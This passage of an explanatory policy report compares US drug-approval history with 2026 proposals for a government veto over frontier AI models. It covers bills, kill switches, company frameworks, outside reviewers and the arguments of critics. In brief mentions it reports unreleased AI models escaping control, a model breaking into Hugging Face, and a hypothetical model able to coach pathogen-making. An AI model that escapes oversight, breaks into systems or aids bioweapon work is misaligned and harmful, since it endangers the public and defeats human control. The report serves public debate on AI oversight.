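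| Who can refuse | The FDA, and the sponsor cannot override it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case depends on marginal risk | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| What happens if nobody acts | A first trial may start after 30 days; a drug may not go on sale | Development continues; the policy sets no outside deadline or waiting period | Release waits for safeguards at High; development also stops at Critical | General release waits for an accepted safety case once a model reaches a critical level for misuse |
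| Who can stop the work later | The FDA, by a hold, termination of the IND or withdrawal of approval | The company; in Europe, the Commission can have a model withdrawn | The company; in Europe, the Commission can have a model withdrawn | The company; in Europe, the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

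## The case for a regulator that can refuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether to go ahead with their own models, and no American agency can overrule them. American drug companies were in much the same position a century ago. Supporters of an outside veto argue that those companies often judged their own products badly, that people died as a result, and that Congress's reasons for taking the decision away from them also apply to AI.

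### How drug companies lost the decision

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the federal government could act against adulterated or mislabeled drugs, but only once they were on the market. A company did not have to test a drug for safety before selling it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that doctors already prescribed as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, flavor and smell but not its toxicity, and in September Massengill shipped 240 gallons of it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure, and more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children. FDA staff tracked down all but about six gallons, which patients had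 already drunk.

The agency could seize the product only because of its name. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal grounds to remove it. The company's owner denied responsibility, saying the firm had met a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the results. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but Massengill had not run any, and the law did not require it to. The company paid a fine of about $26,000.

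Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the application took effect by default on the sixtieth day unless the FDA objected, and the agency could extend its review only to 180 days after filing. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked. They could also send an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational" use without first showing the FDA their plans.

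Thalidomide exposed both weaknesses. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it as a sedative, as other companies already did in much of Europe. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She considered the safety evidence too thin and told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each resubmission started a new 60-day clock, and each time she again found the application incomplete. Merrell's staff contacted the agency about 50 times to press for a decision. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she later asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, a German doctor linked it to severe birth defects and its German maker withdrew it. Merrell dropped its American application in March 1962. The drug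 injured about 10,000 children worldwide.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. She refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell had not shown that it was safe, and evidence of harm arrived from abroad during the 14 months of delay. To delay the drug voluntarily, Merrell would have had to give up more than a year of sales because of studies it had not done.

Meanwhile Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as an investigational drug. The doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Many kept poor records, which made it hard for the FDA to trace the tablets later. At least 17 American children had thalidomide injuries, although some of their mothers had obtained the drug overseas. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market, but Merrell controlled human testing, and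 most Americans who took the drug got it through the company's testing program.

Merrell also made MER/29, a cholesterol-lowering drug that the FDA had allowed onto the market in 1960 based on animal studies that the company had partly falsified. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a patient's lawsuit, a California appeals court found that the company had reported four deaths among eight rats in one study when all eight had died. A supervisor had also told a laboratory technician to alter records from a monkey study. The FDA learned of this because the technician's husband carpooled with one of its inspectors. In April 1962 inspectors arrived unannounced and compared the company's records with its application, and Merrell withdrew the drug within days. About 400,000 people had taken it, and hundreds developed cataracts. The company pleaded no contest to criminal charges and paid an $80,000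 fine.

The FDA had the power to refuse the drug MER/29 but approved it because it relied on what the company chose to report. Supporters of an AI regulator therefore usually ask for access to the models and the raw test results as well as a veto.

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years investigating the drug industry, mainly over prices, and his bill had stalled. After the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed them that October. The amendments reversed the default rule: no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to prove through controlled studies that their drugs worked, and they generally had to obtain patients' consent to trials. The FDA gained authority to require animal data before a drug's first use in people. It issued its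 first IND rules in 1963 and added the 30-day wait in 1970.

Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and MER/29 are notorious because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often drug companies made bad decisions. A review that followed the 1962 law covered ordinary products from the whole industry. The FDA had to apply the new standard of effectiveness to drugs that had reached the market since 1938, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine them. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Companies had therefore been selling about 30 percent of these products without good evidence that they worked, though the review did not measure safety.

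### Why supporters think AI needs the same rule

The most direct argument is that companies have a financial interest in going ahead. Several frontier developers are preparing initial public offerings (IPOs). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked in a floor speech whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. He said he was not questioning any individual chief executive. Merrell's managers also had financial reasons to believe that thalidomide was safe, and even an honest manager may demand less evidence for a decision that will earn the company money than for one that will cost it money.

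The people at risk from AI also have less protection than patients do. A patient chooses to take a drug, usually on a doctor's advice. If someone used R-9, the model that can coach an undergraduate through making a pathogen, to start an outbreak, most of the victims would never have used the model or agreed to its release. The developer would bear only a small part of the loss.

A dangerous model may also be impossible to recall. In 1937 FDA staff recovered nearly 98 percent of the poisonous elixir, but if a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the government cannot collect every copy. Supporters conclude that someone has to examine such a model before it is released, since a fine or a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the release.

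Another argument comes from the developers' own frameworks, in which all three companies make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. A regulator with power over every American developer could require the same safeguards from all of them at once, so no company would lose ground to the others by being careful. It could not do this for developers abroad, so the strength of the argument depends on how close they are to American developers in capability.

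In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies made much of this case in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. It cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers, and said that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models escaping control. The signatories want independent examination of a model before a company uses it internally, as well as before its release. The FDA has a comparable early check, because a sponsor must file an IND long before it has a drug to sell.

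Some supporters also argue that the government is already intervening, but without proper rules. After the Trump administration imposed export controls in June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have access to the newest model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes her complaint that the decisions had no law, process or oversight behind them. Her draft bill relies on published frameworks and twice-yearly outside audits, not a veto, but her objection also supports the case for a regulator with a defined procedure, such as the one the FDA must follow for clinical holds.

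### Proposals for an approval agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. Researchers have since worked out what such an agency might borrow from the FDA.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, studied the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices, mainly its rules for the riskiest devices, as a guide to regulating foundation models, large models that other companies build products on. They recommend approval gates at which the developer must prove its model safe, and continuing review after release. Regulators could examine the safety evidence directly, with help from outside specialists, and fees from developers would pay for the work. Critics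 of the FDA worry that its reliance on company fees makes it eager to please the companies it reviews. To address this, Stein and Dunlop would make the fees mandatory and have the regulator, not the developer, choose and pay the outside evaluators.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organization in New York, attributes much of the FDA's strength to its control over entry to the market. Companies that cannot sell a drug without approval have a strong reason to produce the evidence reviewers want. According to the report, the approval requirement also created much of the knowledge about drugs that doctors now rely on, since companies would not have paid for the trials otherwise. The institute does not recommend copying the FDA wholesale. It wants regulators to check whether an AI product does what its seller promises, as well as whether it is safe.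 The 1962 amendments added the same check for drugs, but AI companies' safety frameworks cover only danger.

Cole Salvador offers the most detailed procedure in *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. The process has four stages:

1. The regulator begins examining a project before training starts, and the developer needs its approval to carry out large-scale training.
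2. The developer trains the model, and experiments on it produce evidence about its safety.
3. The regulator decides, on that evidence, whether the developer may deploy the model.
4. Monitoring continues after deployment.

For R-9, the first approval would depend on the company's plans and precautions, since nobody could yet test the model, and the second would depend on what testers found. When they reported that R-9 could help an undergraduate make a pathogen, the company would have to convince the regulator that its classifiers and security were good enough. Under the companies' present frameworks, it has to convince only its own executives. If the regulator did nothing, R-9 would stay unreleased.

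Salvador's training gate comes earlier in development than anything in American drug law, since the FDA does not decide which molecules a company may make in its laboratory. The gate comes this early because a model can do damage before its release, through theft or its own actions on the company's computers. Salvador accepts that the scheme would be hard to run, because the regulator would have to define what makes a model ready for deployment, find experiments reliable enough to judge it, exempt harmless models and catch companies that deployed without approval.

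Anthropic has proposed a federal power of this kind. Its bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The power would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. By contrast, the FDA can impose a clinical hold over an unreasonable risk to a single volunteer.

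### Senator Warner's bills: access before release

Members of Congress introduced several AI safety bills in 2026. Most would let the government examine a model but would not clearly let it refuse one. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, sponsored two.

The first, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061), dates from July. Its text, from Senator Warner's office (2026), covers models that show, or could be modified to show, high performance on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The definition does not depend on how much computing power went into training, so a small but dangerous model would count. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and the software to run it at least 21 days before release. A June executive order already invites companies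 to voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill requires no approval. Suppose R-9's developer gives the NSA the weights on day 0 and the agency's testers discover on day 15 what the model can do. They would send the company guidance, but it could ignore the guidance and release R-9 on day 21. It could also release the model that day if the NSA had not finished testing. A drug's first trial may also begin if the FDA does nothing, but the FDA can stop it.

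A company that withholds access would receive a notice and have seven days to comply. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the guidance that testing would have produced. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $36.5 million, which is about 7 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but a much smaller share for the largest developers.

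Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, goes further and would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The board would also set technical standards and security controls that it could enforce.

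Roll Call's account of these duties doesn't mention the board having to approve each model, but enforceable standards could still work as a partial veto. If a standard required developers to protect the weights of biologically dangerous models from theft, the board could act against a company that released R-9 without that protection. An order to withhold the model would be a refusal, but if the board could only impose a fine, a rich company could pay it and proceed.

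On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. The full Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure shows only that at least one senator opposed it. Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

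### Kill switches and the power to block

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which both supporters and opponents call a kill-switch bill. It is the closest Senate bill to a clinical hold because it is meant to stop a dangerous system that is already running. Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the bill and failed, The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on September 17. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected, citing the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with Paul.

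Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas are sponsoring a similar bill in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). This is a real veto, since the company could not override the order by itself, but it applies only in an emergency. The FDA, by contrast, can stop a trial simply because the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

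In October, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier criticized the kill-switch proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier 2026). He found it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified. The FDA's rules on clinical holds specify all three for a drug trial. A shutdown order for a widely used model would also cut off the hospitals, businesses and government offices that depended on it, whereas a hold interrupts only the trials of a drug that is not yet on sale for the use being tested.

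Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored a bill that would require companies to take part in a federal testing program before deploying advanced AI systems, but would let them deploy even if the results were bad. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up the program and would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Before deploying a system, a company would also have to give the department the information it requested. In a September 2026 op-ed, Hawley again called for mandatory testing before deployment.

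The clearest proposal for a federal veto was in a draft Senate bill that had not been introduced. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate two days later opposed such an override. By September 29 the talks between the parties had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that day that he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

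A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go beyond case-by-case approval. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unlike a drug company that has received a complete response letter, a developer could not win permission for such a system by producing better evidence.

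None of these bills had become law when the country voted in November. In mid-September, senators did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers, which improves the prospects of Warner's approach. In October, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for AI legislation in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). President Trump would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and in September he favored letting the companies regulate themselves.

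### China's gate for public AI services

China already requires many AI services to pass a government check before launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people. Registration is formally a filing, but officials test the service themselves and can delay its launch until they are satisfied. By the end of March 2025 they had registered 346 services.

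A technical standard from February 2024 lists the 31 risks the assessment covers, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

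The Chinese system shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services and make companies wait, which some opponents of licensing consider unworkable. But the regulator mostly checks what a service tells the public, which is much easier to test than whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its developer's control. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. R-9's developer could use it in its own laboratories in China without registering it. If the company applied to offer it to the public, the assessment would examine the model's answers about Chinese politics more closely than its knowledge of pathogens.

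## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering an order that would require companies to prove advanced AI systems safe before releasing them, as drug companies must with new drugs. The White House soon softened the message, and in July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He objected to any central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

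Critics of licensing also replied to Hassett's remark at greater length. Some of their arguments are reasons to trust the developer, but others are only reasons to distrust a government agency, so someone could accept the latter and still want an independent body to decide.

### What the developer knows

On this view, the developer should decide because it understands the model best and can act fastest when something goes wrong. It has the training records, the unreleased versions and the engineers who built them. The model usually runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can tighten a classifier or cut off users within hours. An agency would begin with documents about a system it had never used. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, asked why anyone would expect politicians to see the way forward when the best technologists were struggling to.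 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports regulation but acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs.

Events in 2026 support the claim about speed better than the claim about knowledge. OpenAI paused part of Astra's training because it suspected the model was Critical. But it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

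Advocates of outside approval reply that a veto would only prevent a company from going ahead alone. It would not slow down a company that wanted to stop, as MacroGenics did before the FDA acted. The FDA learns about a drug by demanding patients' data and inspecting the clinics. Whether that would work for AI depends on how much outsiders with full access could learn about a model before a newer one replaced it.

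### The missing test

An approval agency needs a standard, and critics say nobody has one. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, separates risk, where people can estimate the odds of a known failure, from uncertainty, where they do not know what might fail. It places generative AI under uncertainty. Developers have worked for years to stop hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, but have not eliminated them. If the people with full access to a model cannot predict its failures, an agency cannot certify it as safe, and any certificate it issued would give the public false confidence.

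Hallucinations are a weak example because a regulator concerned with catastrophes would want to know whether R-9 can coach an undergraduate through making a pathogen, and testers can try that. It would be much harder for them to show that R-9's safeguards will withstand every trick users later invent, and AEI's point is persuasive there. But if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the developer cannot either, and the argument does not settle whether the model should be released or held back.

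Advocates of government approval also reply that people tend to develop tests once there is demand for them, as the AI Now Institute argues happened with drugs. It is unclear whether a legal requirement would likewise produce reliable tests of AI models or would lock early, poor ones into law.

### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that slow drug approvals caused thousands of deaths a year. Its first example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Officials take the blame when an approved drug harms someone, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting, so they lean toward delay. AI models can help doctors read scans, find rare diseases and match patients to trials. A slow review would postpone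 all of these uses at once, which on this view could do more harm than delaying any single drug.

Critics who fear that licensing would cause delay cite long timelines from other industries. Out of Control contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a model typically stays current. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Daniel Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Neither figure predicts how long a model review would last. Most of a drug's 10 to 15 years goes on laboratory work and trials, and the FDA aims to finish a standard review within ten months of filing. Senator Warner's second bill would require access to a model 45 days before release, or 10 to 15 percent of the time it stays current by the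 newsletter's figures. However, Warner's waiting period would end automatically, while a review with a veto would end only when the agency was satisfied.

Advocates of approval add that users would still have the company's previous model during a review, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no treatment. The two sides disagree about how long reviews would last in practice, and whether the benefits people lost by waiting would outweigh the harm reviewers prevented.

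Many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in remarks quoted by Encode, an AI policy group. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would delay access to the models for the public and independent experts. This is a strong objection to requiring review only before release, but a much weaker one to proposals such as Salvador's, which would begin the review before training.

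### Capture and political favor

Much of the cost of complying with a licensing law is the same for a large company as for a small one. If an application cost $5 million, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales and all the revenue of a startup with $5 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the rules. A licensing office would therefore tend to protect the firms it was supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Anthropic in November, calling its plan "regulatory capture" and saying that big laboratories could absorb the costs while makers of small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Sacks also objected that a cutoff of 10^25 training operations would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks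 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June uses that cutoff but adds a financial test. It covers a developer only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most startups would be exempt, which carries a risk because small models that anyone can download and customize may have few safeguards. How much a law would favor large companies depends on how much the smaller developers it covers would have to spend on compliance.

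Officials could also use a licensing office against companies they disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions from it. Castro thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up the company's commercial releases.

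The events of June 2026 weaken this argument as a defense of present practice. The government had no licensing law, yet it used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed for AI but finds this informal control worse in some respects. A statute would at least require officials to publish their reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. The FDA's record is some of the best evidence on whether such limits restrain officials in practice.

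### Speech

American law punishes fraud, defamation and incitement after the fact, but it seldom requires permission to publish. Castro regards AI models as information products, closer to software and publishing than to drugs. If he is right, an approval rule looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it happens, which the First Amendment generally forbids. He notes that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The Cato Institute argues more broadly that voluntary standards and zealous auditors could lead developers to narrow the range of lawful speech their models produce.

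As a remedy, Cato suggests keeping the rules neutral about content and confining them to a short list of catastrophic harms. Many advocates of approval want much the same. An examiner could ask whether R-9 will help someone make a pathogen and ignore its views on taxes. Critics fear a regulator like China's, which tests what models say about politics. Even a narrow test would hold back all of R-9's answers, including the lawful ones, while the review lasted. The courts must decide how far the Constitution protects those answers. The factual dispute is whether examiners would test only for dangerous abilities once they had power over the whole model.

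### Competitors abroad

An American agency could not refuse a model built in another country. Castro argues that foreign developers will keep working and that anyone can download the models whose weights they publish. He concludes that requiring approval would burden American companies without keeping dangerous abilities from determined people, and compares it to restricting encrypted messaging by mainstream American providers.

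The conclusion depends on timing. If a foreign developer publishes a model with R-9's biological skills a month after R-9 is ready, refusing R-9 gains a month. If it takes two years, governments have two years to stockpile medicines and improve their disease surveillance. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as export controls on chips. The two sides therefore disagree about how far behind foreign developers are in the abilities that matter, which may differ from how far behind they are overall.

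### Lawsuits and reputation

Companies that hurt people pay damages and lose customers. If those penalties are large enough, a developer already has good reason to hold back an unsafe model, and an approval agency would only add delay. Castro's comparison with publishing relies on liability after the fact. The best evidence about reputation comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. His account describes a reward for visible good conduct, but it does not show that anyone punishes a dangerous release.

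Amodei himself does not think liability is enough. He wants regulation as well as lawsuits, and he does not want compliance with a new law to shield a company from being sued. Just Security, a legal policy site, describes an industry strategy of opposing AI laws on the ground that general law already covers the harms, then arguing in court that general law does not reach AI. Plaintiffs are now testing that argument in cases about chatbots, suicide and violence. If the companies win, there will be much less reason to believe that liability already deters them. Even if they lose, damages could not cover the harm from a pandemic. It is still uncertain how often courts will hold a developer responsible for what its model does or helps a user do, and how much money they will award.

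### Opposition on principle and for now

Krishnan opposes licensing on principle and said it was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". Sacks has a similar view. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported in September that he thought fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic". Castro and *Out of Control* also reject a government veto but want more government testing. Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models in cooperation with their developers.

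Others make narrower objections that could lose force as conditions change. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously but prefers measures that nobody is likely to regret, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025. On the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), he discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting, and a voluntary testing scheme that he and Kevin Frazier have proposed. Congress could supply that authority, and Londoño asks it for a statute with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks.

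From 2023 to 2025 Anthropic supported only transparency laws, because it could not yet tell which dangers would appear or how to test for them, and a premature law might have missed the real ones. It has since changed its position. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks were now clear, citing Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed banks and governments. The arguments about knowledge and testing can stop applying as evaluators improve, but better tests would not resolve the arguments about speech and political favor.

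### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has gone furthest toward accepting a government veto. In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and calls for mandatory testing by a government agency or government-authorized private evaluators. Officials could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

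The accompanying framework lists powers lawmakers could give a reviewing agency and limits they could place on them. Officials could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies and forbid it from relying on its own assessment of risk. Under that last limit, the agency could not block R-9 as too dangerous if the company and a qualified evaluator both judged it safe enough. FDA reviewers, by contrast, can reanalyze the data and reach their own conclusion. Anthropic also says governments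 could start with something lighter.

OpenAI has asked for more outside checking but has been less clear about who could block a release. In its June proposal, the outside evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September the company urged Congress to require independent assessment, incident reports, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. It also backed four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient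 safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. That principle does not by itself settle who would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, read the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Google's position is less clear. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. A government could accept that principle and still let developers decide whether to release each model.

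Americans for Responsible Innovation complained after the June interventions that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Anthropic's framework comes close to requiring this, since it would let an agency act when an evaluator found the remaining risk too high, but the framework describes this as one possible approach.

Sacks has a simpler answer, which Bolt (2026) reported in September in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He says the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each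 model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants more than voluntary restraint because OpenAI and Google had no duty to wait too: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

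## The case for outside reviewers without a government veto

Some people agree that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, but do not want a government agency to approve each one. They would rather have outsiders examine the models and safeguards, with enough access to find faults and enough independence to report them. On this view, much of a regulator's effect comes just from reading the evidence. A company prepares more carefully when it knows that a competent outsider will check its work, and it takes a risk if it ignores a serious fault that the outsider has reported in writing. Private reviewers could also start sooner than a new agency, and would be harder for officials to use against a company they disliked.

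Drug trials offer precedents, because the FDA shares the work of protecting volunteers with reviewers who are not on its staff.

### Ethics boards

A private body can hold a real veto over drug trials. Nearly every American drug trial needs the approval of an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics board that the maker of G-17 promised to use. A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist. eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations* requires a majority of the members at a meeting to approve a study before it can go ahead. The board can demand changes or refuse the study. It must review a running study at least once a year, and it can suspend one that has caused unexpected serious harm. Officials at a hospital or university may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not approved.

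The board decides whether to use its veto by weighing the risks to participants against the expected benefits. Under the rules, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. A board under the same rules could protect volunteers in a laboratory study of R-9, but not the people a pathogen might later infect.

Most boards used to belong to universities and hospitals, which had their own reasons to want research to go ahead. Private, often commercial, independent boards now review many trials for a fee. A sponsor that dislikes one board's answer can usually try another. Members of Congress called this "IRB shopping" at a 2009 hearing. BioWorld reported that Representative Bart Stupak defined it there as choosing boards by how quickly and cheaply they approve studies. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews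 by other boards, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

The hearing discussed an undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO staff invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent the study to three independent boards, chosen partly because they required little initial paperwork. Two boards raised so many questions that GAO gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the study, but there were none, and one of its employees later called the study "junk". A member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

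The remaining board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". GAO had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device. The board did not check, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which closed soon afterwards.

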